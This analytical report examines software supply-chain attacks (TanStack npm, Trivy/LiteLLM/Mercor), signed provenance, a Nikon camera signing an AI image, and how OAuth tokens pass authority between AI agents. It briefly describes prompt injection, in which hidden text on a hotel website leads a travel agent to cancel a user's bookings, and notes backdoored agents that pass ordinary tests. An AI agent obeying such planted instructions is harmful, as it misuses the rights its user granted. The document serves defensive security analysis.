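TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of its packages has about 12 million downloads a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each, in about six minutes. SLSA and TanStack's *Postmortem* describe the same chain of weaknesses:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code inside the trusted project before anyone had approved it.
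2. That code placed altered files in a cache that the project's release build also used. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, but the files stayed in the cache.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated and harmless change. This started the release build, which loaded the altered files.
4. The attacker's code, now running inside the release build, took the short-lived token with which the build proves its identity. It used the token to publish straight to npm and to sign provenance through Sigstore.

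The attacker did not need a maintainer's password. The signed records named the correct repository, workflow and build service, because the packages did come out of TanStack's release build. But the records had no field for whether the code running in the build was the code TanStack meant to run.

SLSA calls the attestations a record of what the platform observed. That slightly overstates the platform's role, because by SLSA's own account the attacker's code did the signing. The attestations' details were correct because Sigstore takes the signer's identity from the token, and the token belonged to TanStack's build.

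The malicious code also stole credentials and used them to infect other projects. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, including Mistral AI's libraries for JavaScript and Python. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, cites a finding by Wiz that the credential-stealing code didn't work in the Mistral AI versions because the attacker had assembled it incorrectly. That mistake probably protected the developers who installed them. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack reached the company's GitHub environment, but not its customers' production systems.

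### Whether level 3 failed

The first reports treated the attack as a failure of level 3, the highest level of provenance. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity had detected the attack, wrote the same day in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the packages carried valid level 3 provenance, and called this the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested malicious packages. A week later, Hartman repeated the level 3 description, attributing it to StepSecurity and two other security companies, and advised readers to stop treating provenance as sufficient.

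SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform met only level 2. An earlier build had poisoned the cache of a later one, and code running inside a build had gained access to the signing identity. Level 3 forbids both, so by SLSA's account a platform that met its requirements would have blocked the attacker's route.

SLSA is defending its own framework, but its reply is right about the level. GitHub says in its documentation that its artefact attestations, a closely related feature that also uses Sigstore, provide level 2 by themselves. The compromised build also fails the OWASP test, because someone who had taken over the build job produced a trusted attestation.

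The mistake is easy to make because the attestation that Kurmi published names the build service but doesn't state a level. Readers have to learn from another source what level that service meets. Under SLSA, someone is supposed to assess each build platform first. Verifiers then trust its signing key up to the level the platform was assessed at. Without that assessment, "level 3" is an unchecked claim, and in this case several publications repeated it within a week.

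The other half of SLSA's reply, that level 3 would have prevented the attack, needs more qualification. Projects on GitHub usually reach level 3 by moving their build into a shared, vetted workflow that they can't alter. TanStack points out that GitHub shares one cache among a project's builds by design. A project that adopted the vetted workflow but kept loading files from the old cache could presumably still build a harmful package, and the workflow would then sign it. SLSA advises choosing a builder that isolates caches at the platform level, which is stricter than requiring the shared workflow.

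Someone also has to reject packages that lack the expected provenance record. Suppose level 3 had kept the attacker from using the signing identity, but the attacker had still obtained a token that could publish to npm. The malicious packages would then have appeared without level 3 provenance, and anyone who installed them without checking would have been no better protected.

Kurmi wrote that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. SLSA also acknowledges that a record can't show whether the code that ran was the code its producer meant to run, and that no policy applied to the record afterwards can make up for this.

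### Which other checks would have worked

SLSA proposes several additions to build provenance. TanStack's timeline makes it possible to work out which of them would have flagged these particular packages:

| Check | Would it have flagged the packages? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | No | The signing identity was genuine |
| Expected repository, workflow and builder | No | All three were the usual ones |
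| Signed records of source review | Probably not | Maintainers had accepted the changes that started both builds, and those changes were harmless |
| Alert when a failed build publishes | Yes | Both builds failed their tests |
| Independent rebuild | Yes, if the build is reproducible | A rebuilder would not have loaded the poisoned cache |

The source review records, which belong to a newer part of SLSA, state how each change entered a project, including who reviewed it and whether the project's protections were on. They would help against a malicious change that a careless reviewer accepts, but in TanStack's case the malicious proposal did its damage without anyone accepting it. An audit of the project's automated checks would have been more useful. TanStack admits it hadn't done one, although the dangerous setting was well known.

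The alert requires the fewest resources of these measures. TanStack's build skipped its normal publishing step because the tests failed, so no package should have appeared. The first build ended in failure eight seconds after its packages reached npm. The second batch arrived more than five minutes later, so an automatic freeze on publishing could have stopped it.

Such an alert could probably have brought the response forward by only about half an hour, because an outside researcher publicly reported the attack about that long after the first packages appeared. SLSA's claim that an alert could have cut the exposure by hours therefore looks too high. Much of the later delay came from removing the packages, because npm doesn't let a project delete a version that other packages depend on. TanStack also says it was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, and a more careful attacker would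 not have set off an alert.

In independent rebuilding, another organisation builds the same source code on its own machines and publishes the result, which users can install instead of the original. This doesn't rely on the attacker making a mistake. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give an identical file, anyone can also compare the two versions, and a difference shows that something went wrong in one of them.

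SLSA lists several reasons why it doesn't require this:

- The rebuilders must be truly independent. If they all run the same build software, one flaw in it could let an attacker into all of them.
- Rebuilding doesn't detect malicious source code or a malicious dependency, since every rebuilder would include the same one.
- Some builds are hard to make reproducible.
- A company with secret source code would have to show it to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of its own.

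Hartman's simpler advice is that developers should name the exact version of each package they use and check its hash against a known good copy. A program set up this way would have kept its old TanStack packages on 11 May. It has to update eventually, but waiting a day before installing any new version would have been enough here, because researchers identified the malicious versions within the hour. Waiting helps only if someone is examining new versions in the meantime.

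### When provenance replaces another check

Whether signed provenance lowers risk overall depends partly on what people stop doing once they have it. Suppose attackers attempt 100 malicious releases, 70 by uploading a file with a stolen password and 30 by working through the project's real pipeline. A company's reviewers examine every new release and catch half of the malicious ones, so 50 get through.

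If the company also requires provenance from the expected pipeline, the 70 uploads fail and the reviewers catch half of the remaining 30, so 15 get through. If it drops the reviews because the packages are now "verified", 30 get through, which is still fewer than the 50 that get through with reviews alone.

Suppose that reviewers would miss 50 of every 100 attacks, and that 60 of the 100 come through the company's real pipeline. If the company replaces its reviews with provenance checks, it lets in 60 malicious releases instead of 50. The change does harm whenever the share of attacks that use the real pipeline is larger than the share that reviewers would miss. The pipeline's share will probably grow, because attackers can choose their route and provenance checks block the easier ones.

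Critics and defenders of provenance can therefore both be right. Provenance is useful as an extra check but is a poor substitute for inspecting the contents, and a "verified" badge encourages people to skip that inspection.

### A camera that signed an AI-generated image

Photographs have a similar problem. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign pictures with C2PA's Content Credentials. Nikon said the authenticity service would increase the credibility of images (Nikon, 2025).

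The Z6III can also combine several exposures into one picture, and the photographer can use an existing file as the first. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera didn't check whether that file was authentic. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, used this to have his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, and that the signed picture passed validation.

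As with TanStack, a genuine signer signed a file after someone had interfered with its inputs. The camera did produce the file, but a viewer would take the signature to mean the camera had photographed the scene.

Nikon suspended the service, which only stopped owners from getting new certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. But revocation works only if the people who rely on a certificate check whether it is still valid, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites kept accepting Horshack's false images. Revoking every certificate also affects honest photographers, whose signed pictures may now fail that check.

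A verification status is more useful in practice if it includes details of the check. A company that collects photographs for training might use camera signatures to keep out AI-generated images. If it checked each signature once and stored only the word "verified", it could not easily find the doubtful Nikon pictures later. If it also stored the camera model, the certificate and the date of the check, it could find every picture signed by a Z6III and examine those again.

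### Signed datasets and models

SLSA's specification can cover any artefact, so a laboratory could produce the same kind of record for a training run. The record would list the computing cluster, the code version and the hashes of the dataset and starting model. Few models on public hubs have a comparable record, though even a level 2 record would make it harder to pass off an altered model as a well-known laboratory's work.

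The TanStack attack has a close parallel in training. Large training runs often stop and resume from a checkpoint on shared storage. If someone with access to that storage altered the checkpoint, the record could correctly name the cluster, the code and the dataset, and the model would still be compromised. Level 3's rule for caches requires a build to give the same output with or without the cache, but checking this for a model is impractical because it would mean repeating months of training. A better rule for models would be to treat each checkpoint as an input and record its hash and the job that wrote it.

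Once a harmful model exists, the checks that worked for TanStack are mostly unavailable:

- **Reading the contents.** Researchers recognised the malicious packages quickly because they could read the code. Nobody can find a back door by reading a model's weights.
- **Failed tests.** TanStack's builds failed their own tests. The agents that Hu and colleagues gave a back door did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.
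- **Rebuilding.** Training isn't exactly repeatable, so a mismatch would not reveal tampering.

A second organisation can still reproduce some steps before and after training. Liu and Tsai reproduced most of the quantized files they tried once they had the right settings. Filtering and deduplicating a dataset are also ordinary computing, so a second organisation could repeat them exactly if the publisher kept the raw pages and recorded any random choices. Repeating these steps would reveal changes an intruder made to the dataset during processing, but not poisoned text already in the raw pages.

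For training, the closest substitute for an independent rebuild is the partial re-running that Choi and colleagues tested, which can miss small changes. A laboratory with a weak training cluster therefore mostly can't rely on rebuilders to detect tampering, the way a software project with a weak build platform can. Isolation during training matters more than it does for ordinary software because there is so little chance of discovering tampering afterwards.

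### What would settle the question

The calculation above depends on two numbers that researchers could measure. One is the share of attacks that come through a project's real pipeline. A study could examine every malicious npm release over two years from projects that normally publish provenance. It would record how the attacker got in, whether a check for the expected provenance would have failed, and whether level 3 isolation would have blocked the attack. The sample would leave out attacks that provenance had already deterred, so the study should also compare similar projects before and after they adopted provenance.

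The other number to measure is how much less carefully people review a package when they see a badge. Experimenters could give professional reviewers a mix of safe and malicious packages and show a "verified provenance" badge on a random half of each kind. If reviewers catch 60% of the malicious packages without a badge and 50% with one, the experimenters would need roughly 390 reviews of malicious packages in each group to detect the difference reliably.

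If most attacks came from outside the pipeline and reviewers were as careful with the badge as without it, registries would have good reason to require provenance everywhere. If many attacks came through the pipeline, or the badge made reviewers less careful, registries should first ensure that build platforms meet level 3 and word the badge more modestly, for example "built by this project's pipeline".

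Claims to level 3 can be tested directly. Outside testers could take over a build job on each platform, with its operator's permission, and try to sign a false record or poison another build's cache. A laboratory could run a similar test on a training cluster by letting testers alter a checkpoint partway through a small training run, then checking whether its records, its tests or a partial re-run revealed the change. If only the re-run revealed it, a signature on a model would be weak evidence that the model is sound, unless the laboratory could also show that nobody had been able to interfere with the training.

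## Whether authority can safely pass from one agent to the next

The attacker who took TanStack's build token could act as the project until the token expired. AI agents give each other tokens like this on purpose, so that one can hand part of a job to another.

Suppose A vouches for B, and B vouches for C. A service that trusts A can conclude that A gave B some authority and that B claims to have passed some of it to C. It can't conclude that A would have trusted C, that A let B pass the authority on, or that A had identified the right person. As Li and Xia point out, evidence of an agent's identity does not establish its authority unless a delegation ties that agent to a particular action and scope.

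People who favour signing expect a signature at every hop to expose an agent that claims more authority than it received. Supporters of the issuer-first view think the worst errors happen at the first login and later signatures only pass them on. People who prefer proofs want each service to be able to confirm for itself that authority shrank along the way. Those who want a status on every claim would have the token record how the user's identity was checked.

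### How token exchange records a chain

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the usual way to pass a user's authority along. It lets a program swap one token for another at an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.

Imagine that Maya asks her AI assistant for a flight to Lisbon under $400. The assistant gives the job to an AI travel agent, which buys from a booking service. If all of them use one authorisation server, the chain works like this:

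1. Maya logs in and approves the assistant. The server issues a token with Maya as its subject.
2. The assistant sends the server that token, along with an actor token that identifies the assistant. The server checks both and issues a new token for use with the travel agent.
3. The travel agent sends the server the token it received, along with its own actor token, and gets a token for the booking service.

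| Token | Subject (`sub`) | Current actor (`act`) | Earlier actor (nested `act`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued after Maya's login | Maya | None | None |
| For the travel agent | Maya | Assistant | None |
| For the booking service | Maya | Travel agent | Assistant |

The main fields of the last token would look like this, with `aud` naming the service that should accept it:

```
{
  "aud": "booking-service",
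  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

Maya's $400 limit is missing from the scope, which is a list of labels that each service defines for itself. The server can issue a narrower scope at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes more generally between recording a delegation chain and narrowing the authority that passes along it.

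The record of the chain can also be missing. If the travel agent sends no actor token, the booking service can't tell the agent from Maya, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Even with an actor token, the server decides whether to name both parties. Nested `act` fields can record the original chain, so *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of it.

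### Why earlier actors must not decide access

Under the standard, the booking service may base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The restriction is sensible because the server signs the whole token and the earlier actors sign nothing. The server's signed token is therefore the booking service's only evidence that the assistant took part.

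The nested field therefore gives an auditor a lead to check in the assistant's own logs. The rule also means that if the booking service learns that attackers have taken over the assistant, it isn't supposed to reject tokens because the assistant appears in their history. The authorisation server has to stop issuing them. Cancelling Maya's original token may not be enough either, because an exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. Under the standard, whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one depends on the system. Short token lifetimes reduce the damage. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

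*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up that reached the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, describes a way to forge the record of which agents acted for a user. If attackers control the travel agent and get hold of a credential belonging to a refund agent that works for another customer, they can send the server that credential along with Maya's token. Each is valid, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server then signs a token that shows the refund agent acting for Maya, lists the assistant as the earlier actor, and omits the travel agent.

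The false entry here is the current actor, which the booking service is entitled to rely on, although the write-up concentrates on the nested history. Treating that history as informational therefore doesn't help. If refund agents have wider powers than travel agents, the attackers gain those powers as well as someone to blame.

A token can include a `may_act` field that names who may act for its subject. This helps, but the field is hard to fill in when the assistant doesn't yet know which agents it will need. A server could also require the actor token to belong to the program making the request. The write-up is one person's analysis of the standard, made with the help of AI tools, and reports no attack on a running system. It cites a related flaw in Microsoft's identity service, where a backend accepted actor tokens without checking which organisation they came from.

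### An email address that nobody checked

Every token in Maya's chain depends on the first login. In June 2023 the identity company Descope disclosed a flaw, which it named nOAuth, in how some applications handled "Log in with Microsoft". Microsoft's identity service, now called Entra ID, sends the application a signed token about the user. It includes a subject identifier that doesn't change and often an email address, which an organisation's administrator could set to anything without proving control of the mailbox. An attack took four steps:

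1. The attacker opens an organisation account with Microsoft and creates a user in it.
2. The attacker changes that user's email address to Maya's.
3. The attacker chooses "Log in with Microsoft" on a website that recognises customers by email address.
4. The website opens Maya's account, even if Maya has never had a Microsoft account.

Microsoft's documentation already advised developers not to identify users this way. Descope found the flaw in several large applications, including a design app with millions of monthly users. It also found two companies that ran logins for other businesses and merged accounts with matching email addresses. This mistake exposed all their customers that offered Microsoft login.

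If the website runs Maya's assistant, the error can pass through the whole chain. The attacker logs in as Maya and asks for a flight. The server issues a token with Maya as the subject, the assistant and the travel agent exchange it in turn, and the booking service receives exactly the token shown above. Every signature is valid, and the scope may have narrowed at each hop. The booking service cannot discover that the login relied on an address somebody typed into a form.

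Okta's *Saying “No Thanks” to nOAuth* (2023) explains that fixing nOAuth requires work by both Microsoft and application developers. Microsoft stopped sending unverified email addresses by default to applications registered after June 2023. Developers of older applications had to change their code to identify users by the combination of issuer and subject.

Many vendors fixed the flaw, but not all. In late 2024, Eric Woodruff of the security company Semperis examined 1,017 applications in Microsoft's gallery and found 104 that let anyone sign up. He then attacked his own test accounts from a second organisation he controlled. He got into nine of the 104, including a human resources platform, according to results Semperis published in 2025. Some vendors believed they had already fixed the flaw. The attacker never interacts with the victim's organisation, so its extra login checks never run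 and customers could do little to protect themselves.

TechRadar's *Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability allows full account takeover* estimates that more than 15,000 applications are at risk by applying a 10% rate to some 150,000 applications. That rate is extrapolated from nine cases among 104 applications. Even if the 104 had been a random sample, the true rate could be from about 5% to 16%, and applications with open sign-up may differ from the rest.

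### An address that was checked but had changed hands

In January 2025 Truffle Security publicised a related problem with "Sign in with Google". In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey describes buying the domain of a startup that had closed and recreating its employees' email addresses. The old emails were gone, but he could log in to former employees' accounts on ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and HR systems that held social security numbers.

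Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale. He estimated more than 10 million accounts by multiplying that number by an assumed ten employees per company and ten services per employee.

Unlike the nOAuth attacker, Ayrey controlled the addresses. Google's information about who owned the domain was correct and up to date, but the services took it to mean that a former employee had come back.

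Google told Candid.Technology that companies should close down their domains properly and that applications should use the subject identifier (*Google OAuth flaw exposes millions to data breach risk*). Ayrey replies that the identifier isn't stable enough. He quotes an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who saw it change in 0.04% of Google logins. Google first marked his report "won't fix", then reopened it in December 2024 and said it was working on a fix.

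If the engineer's figure is right, applications could ask for more evidence whenever the identifier changes, instead of locking those users out or letting everyone in. Descope recommends emailing the user a link before merging accounts. This defeats nOAuth because the attacker can't read Maya's email, but it wouldn't stop the buyer of an expired domain, who would receive the link and click it.

### A helper with more rights than its user

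A program can also misuse its authority when every login is correct. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, and the term now covers any program that misuses its broad rights on behalf of someone with fewer.

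A travel agent that serves thousands of customers could easily become one. Suppose it holds a key to all their bookings, and Maya asks for another customer's itinerary. If the agent uses its own key, the booking service receives a fully authorised request. If the agent has to present a token with Maya as subject, the service can allow only what falls within all three limits:

allowed actions = Maya's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the token's scope

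This protects other customers from Maya but doesn't protect Maya from misuse of her own rights. A hotel could hide instructions on its website telling visiting agents to cancel their users' existing reservations. Maya has the right to cancel hers, so a token with a broad enough scope would permit it.

Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. The token doesn't forbid the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. To prevent that, the system has to consider what the agent has already done, and a fixed list of scopes can't express a rule that depends on past actions.

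### Tokens that each holder can only narrow

In ordinary OAuth, only the authorisation server can narrow a token. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder do it. They use a keyed hash, written HMAC, which nobody can compute without the key. The server uses a secret k to create a token for Maya's flight, and each holder can add a condition:

- t₀ = HMAC(k, "book flights for Maya")
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "under $400")
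- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "only the 9 a.m. flight to Lisbon")

The assistant adds the price limit and gives the travel agent t₁ but not t₀. The travel agent can add the third line but can't remove the second without t₀. The booking service knows k, so it can recompute the sequence and check every condition.

A condition restricts only the agents after the one that added it. The assistant still has t₀ and could spend more than $400 itself, so it would be safer for the server to add Maya's limit at the start. Anyone who can check a macaroon also has the secret needed to create one. *AIP* therefore describes macaroons as suitable within a single organisation where all verifiers are trustworthy. It reports that Google DeepMind researchers have nonetheless proposed macaroon-based delegation tokens for agents.

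Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each block of conditions contains a new public key, and the holder gets the matching secret key. To add a block, the holder signs it with that secret key and includes another new public key for the next holder. Any service that knows the issuer's public key can verify the whole sequence but can't create tokens.

*AgentCap* (2026) adds a rule stating which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times. Each agent also signs what it passes on. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking at every hop that the signature is valid, that the authority didn't widen and that nobody has revoked the token, without relying on earlier results. Revocation gets complicated when agents share helper agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA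 that removes a single link and lets a shared helper keep its access as long as another valid chain of authority leads to it.

To check that authority didn't widen, software has to determine which of two permissions is narrower. "Under $300" is narrower than "under $400", but "economy class" can't be ranked against either. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) accepts that each field has to define its own ordering. Macaroons and Biscuit avoid the comparison by requiring every condition to hold, but the final service then has to be able to interpret all of them.

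None of these formats can correct a mistake in the first grant. If S₀ is the set of actions the original token allows and each holder can only remove actions, then S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂, and later agents can inherit any action that S₀ wrongly includes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a language model may choose the initial scope. If the assistant's model interprets "find me a flight" as permission to buy one, later agents can receive that permission even when every holder follows the narrowing rule.

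### Tokens and mandates for one transaction

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) takes a different approach within a single company. When a request arrives at the booking service, an internal server issues a short-lived token containing the user's identity and the details of the request. The company's seat, price and payment systems all receive that token. A compromised seat system can't change the passenger or the amount without detection, because it can't sign a new version of the token.

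Request details are only as reliable as the system that supplied them. During the IETF's review, mailing list participant Dmitry (2026) recommended accepting these details only from specific systems and for specific calls. He also raised limiting tokens to particular recipients and using them between companies. By August 2026 the OAuth group had agreed on the draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that puts the agent in the `act` field and the person or organisation it represents in `sub`.

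Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases in September 2025. Its main evidence is a mandate, a statement that the shopper signs. If Maya is present, the merchant signs a list of the items and the total, and Maya approves it with a key on her device. If she is away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as the route, the price limit and an expiry date. A third mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part.

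A signed total is much more specific than a scope such as "flights:book", and the record can now include the $400 limit. But the merchant and the payment network still have to accept that the signing key belongs to Maya. An attacker who took over her account and registered a new device could sign valid mandates. Conditions signed in advance also leave the agent some choice, so it could buy an unsuitable ticket for $399.

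### What the newest drafts would add

*AI Identity* (April 2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace authority back to the person who started it. Several drafts try to fill that gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of OAuth token. McGuinness's *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* explains that the token could keep earlier actors' keys as history, but a service would check only the presenter's key.

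*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines "declared" chains, in which everyone relies on the authorisation server's account, and "verified" chains, in which each actor also signs its own step. A running hash ties each step to the ones before it. This should make splicing harder, because a thief with the refund agent's credential but not its signing key couldn't sign the false step. A recipient may be shown every actor, a selection or only the current one. Showing fewer actors protects privacy but gives the recipient less to judge. The draft does not cover whether the request itself is safe.

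*SentinelAgent* (2026) also links its tokens by hash and requires each token's sender to be the previous token's recipient. It defines the first sender as a human user, but the login has to establish that the sender is one.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder, because each company has its own authorisation server. An IETF draft on preserving identity and authorisation across such boundaries was close to approval in 2026, but Hallam-Baker (2026) reviewed its security in June and gave it the result "has issues". Two more revisions had followed by late July.

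| Method | What gets checked at each hop | What everyone accepts from the first issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The server checks the subject and actor tokens | The user's identity, the first scope and the record of the chain |
| Macaroons | Nothing until the final service recomputes the hashes and tests each condition | The user's identity and the first grant |
| Biscuit | Any service can follow the signatures and test each condition | The user's identity and the first grant |
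| *AgentCap* | Signature, narrowing and revocation | The first grant |
| Transaction tokens | Each internal system checks one signature | The user's identity and the details of the request |
| AP2 mandates | The merchant and payment firms check the shopper's signature | That the key belongs to the shopper |
| Verified actor chains | Each actor's signed step | The user's identity |

None of the methods in the table rechecks Maya's identity, so none would have stopped nOAuth, and the issuer-first view is right about that case. The signing view has the better answer when an intermediate agent asks for too much, because checking Maya's identity wouldn't stop a hijacked travel agent from booking first class.

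### The case for short chains and fresh approval

Some engineers would rather avoid long delegation chains than secure them. Errors accumulate as agents delegate, as in Mittal's example of three agents in a row, and attackers could take over any agent added to the chain. When the chain is short, investigators also have fewer logs to collect and fewer companies to persuade to hand them over.

*Txn Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes asking for approval when an agent requests a specific operation. The booking service refuses to complete the operation and sends back a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to an authorisation server, which gets approval from Maya or her company and issues a token for that operation. The booking service then has evidence that Maya or her company approved this ticket at this price, and needs to know much less about the agents in between. The proposal also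 uses a token, so it complements the delegation formats more than it replaces them.

Fresh approval works well against the hidden instruction on the hotel's website if Maya reads the request. NIST has warned about users who click "allow" without reading, and an agent that asks 50 times a day will probably make this more common. Requiring approval also defeats part of the purpose of an agent that works overnight.

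A request to Maya helps against a false login only if it reaches the real Maya by a route the attacker doesn't control. A message to the phone she registered a year ago would expose the nOAuth attacker. A prompt inside the hijacked account would go to the attacker, and an email to an expired domain would go to the domain's new owner.

Fresh approval therefore seems best for the few actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and short-lived tokens with narrow permissions seem best for searches and other routine calls. Somebody still has to decide which actions belong in each group, and it shouldn't be a language model.

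### What would settle the question

Researchers could build a test version of Maya's chain and plant four faults in it: a login that relies on an unverified email address, an agent that asks for more access than it received, a mismatched pair of tokens at an exchange, and hidden text that leads an agent to misuse Maya's own rights. They would test each fault against plain token exchange, narrowing tokens, verified actor chains and fresh approval. For each combination, they would count the harmful bookings, the legitimate bookings that failed and the prompts a person had to answer.

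Given the designs, narrowing should stop the greedy agent every time but never stop the false login. The main unknown is how often people notice a bad request among many good ones, so the volunteers who play Maya shouldn't know about the planted faults. To tell a 10% rate of harmful bookings from a 5% rate, the researchers would need about 435 attempts with each method.

The other unknown is how common each fault is outside the laboratory. Someone could repeat Woodruff's test on a random sample of platforms that host AI agents and include the expired-domain attack. Investigators could also sort real incidents by the hop where the error began. If most began at the first login, companies should fix how they identify users before they adopt a new token format. If most began with an agent in the middle, narrowing rights and signing each step would be worth the effort. If most involved agents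 misusing rights that users had really granted, neither fix would help much, and the case for fresh approval would be strongest.

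## Whether outside audits make up for weak checks upstream

A company that buys training data or installs a software library can rarely inspect the supplier's servers, contracts or staff, so it asks for a certificate. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the security measures the supplier says it has. A Type 2 report covers how those measures worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard with a similar purpose.

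An auditor can see evidence that never leaves the supplier, such as a list of who holds which password, and one audit can serve hundreds of customers. But an audit report is also an attestation, so the four views apply to it too. People who favour signing would want every report signed and logged, so that nobody can invent one. On the issuer-first view, the auditor is an issuer that somebody has to check. People who prefer proofs expect little from a test that the customer can't repeat. Those who want a status on every claim would keep the auditor's name, the period examined and the parts left out, since the word "certified" alone doesn't include them.

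Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 offer some evidence. The first reached a supplier of training data, and LiteLLM held security certificates before both.

### From a security scanner to a training data supplier

Trivy is a free program that scans software for known weaknesses. Aqua Security maintains it, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build their own software. The attack passed through three organisations:

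1. In late February attackers exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a privileged token.
2. On 1 March Trivy's team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but missed some.
3. On 19 March the attackers used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on to malicious code.
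4. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious scanner could read the passwords with which LiteLLM publishes its releases.
5. On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.
6. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, used LiteLLM. Intruders had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March.

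Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the first three steps. The malicious code in the add-on stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, blamed the unspecified version and two other weaknesses: all the build steps shared one environment, and the publishing passwords were stored there permanently.

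*TeamPCP Campaign Timeline*, published by the security company CloudSEK in August 2026, traces the Trivy break-in of 19 March, which at first looked like an isolated attack, to a theft on 27 February. It finds that a stolen token kept working for about 20 days. According to the US vulnerability database, which CloudSEK cites, Trivy's team did not cancel all the old credentials at once, so an attacker with one surviving login may have been able to read the new passwords as the team issued them. On 22 March a service account that nobody had considered compromised touched 43 repositories in another organisation.

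CloudSEK also points out a gap in the evidence for the fourth and fifth steps. Nobody has published the build job, the stolen token or the login record that would connect the malicious scanner to the upload. LiteLLM first wrote that it "believed" the compromise came from Trivy, and later called this its current understanding. PyPI states the connection as fact. The link is very likely real, but outsiders are relying on the parties' own accounts.

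Even simple figures about the attack vary. LiteLLM said the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and breaks its figure down step by step, so it seems the better source. Yet SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) still gave 40 minutes in August. The headline's figure of over 2,500 comes from CloudSEK, which describes it as potential exposure and warns against reading it as a count of victims.

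### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. In June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told its experts that an intruder had downloaded personal information. The letter calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, a description that fits Trivy but not LiteLLM.

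The size of the theft is less certain. The Next Web (2026), based on court filings and the hackers' own claims, puts it at about four terabytes, including some three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. If that is right, the thieves have the material a data company would use to check that a contributor is a real doctor. Someone could use a stolen passport scan to pass the same check elsewhere.

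Fortune also mentioned unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their AI projects had leaked. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to a news report republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Contractors have sued Mercor, alleging, among other things, that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits.

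All these accounts describe theft, and none reports that anyone altered training data. But intruders had up to a week inside a supplier's systems, so a customer would want evidence that its data was intact. If the customer had recorded a hash of each batch on delivery, it could confirm that its own copies had not changed since. It would need to compare batches delivered during or after that week with the experts' original work.

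### LiteLLM's certificates and the allegations against Delve

LiteLLM said on its website that it was SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified. TechCrunch reported that the company got its certification through Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing audits. DigitalToday relayed a report that LiteLLM had used Delve twice.

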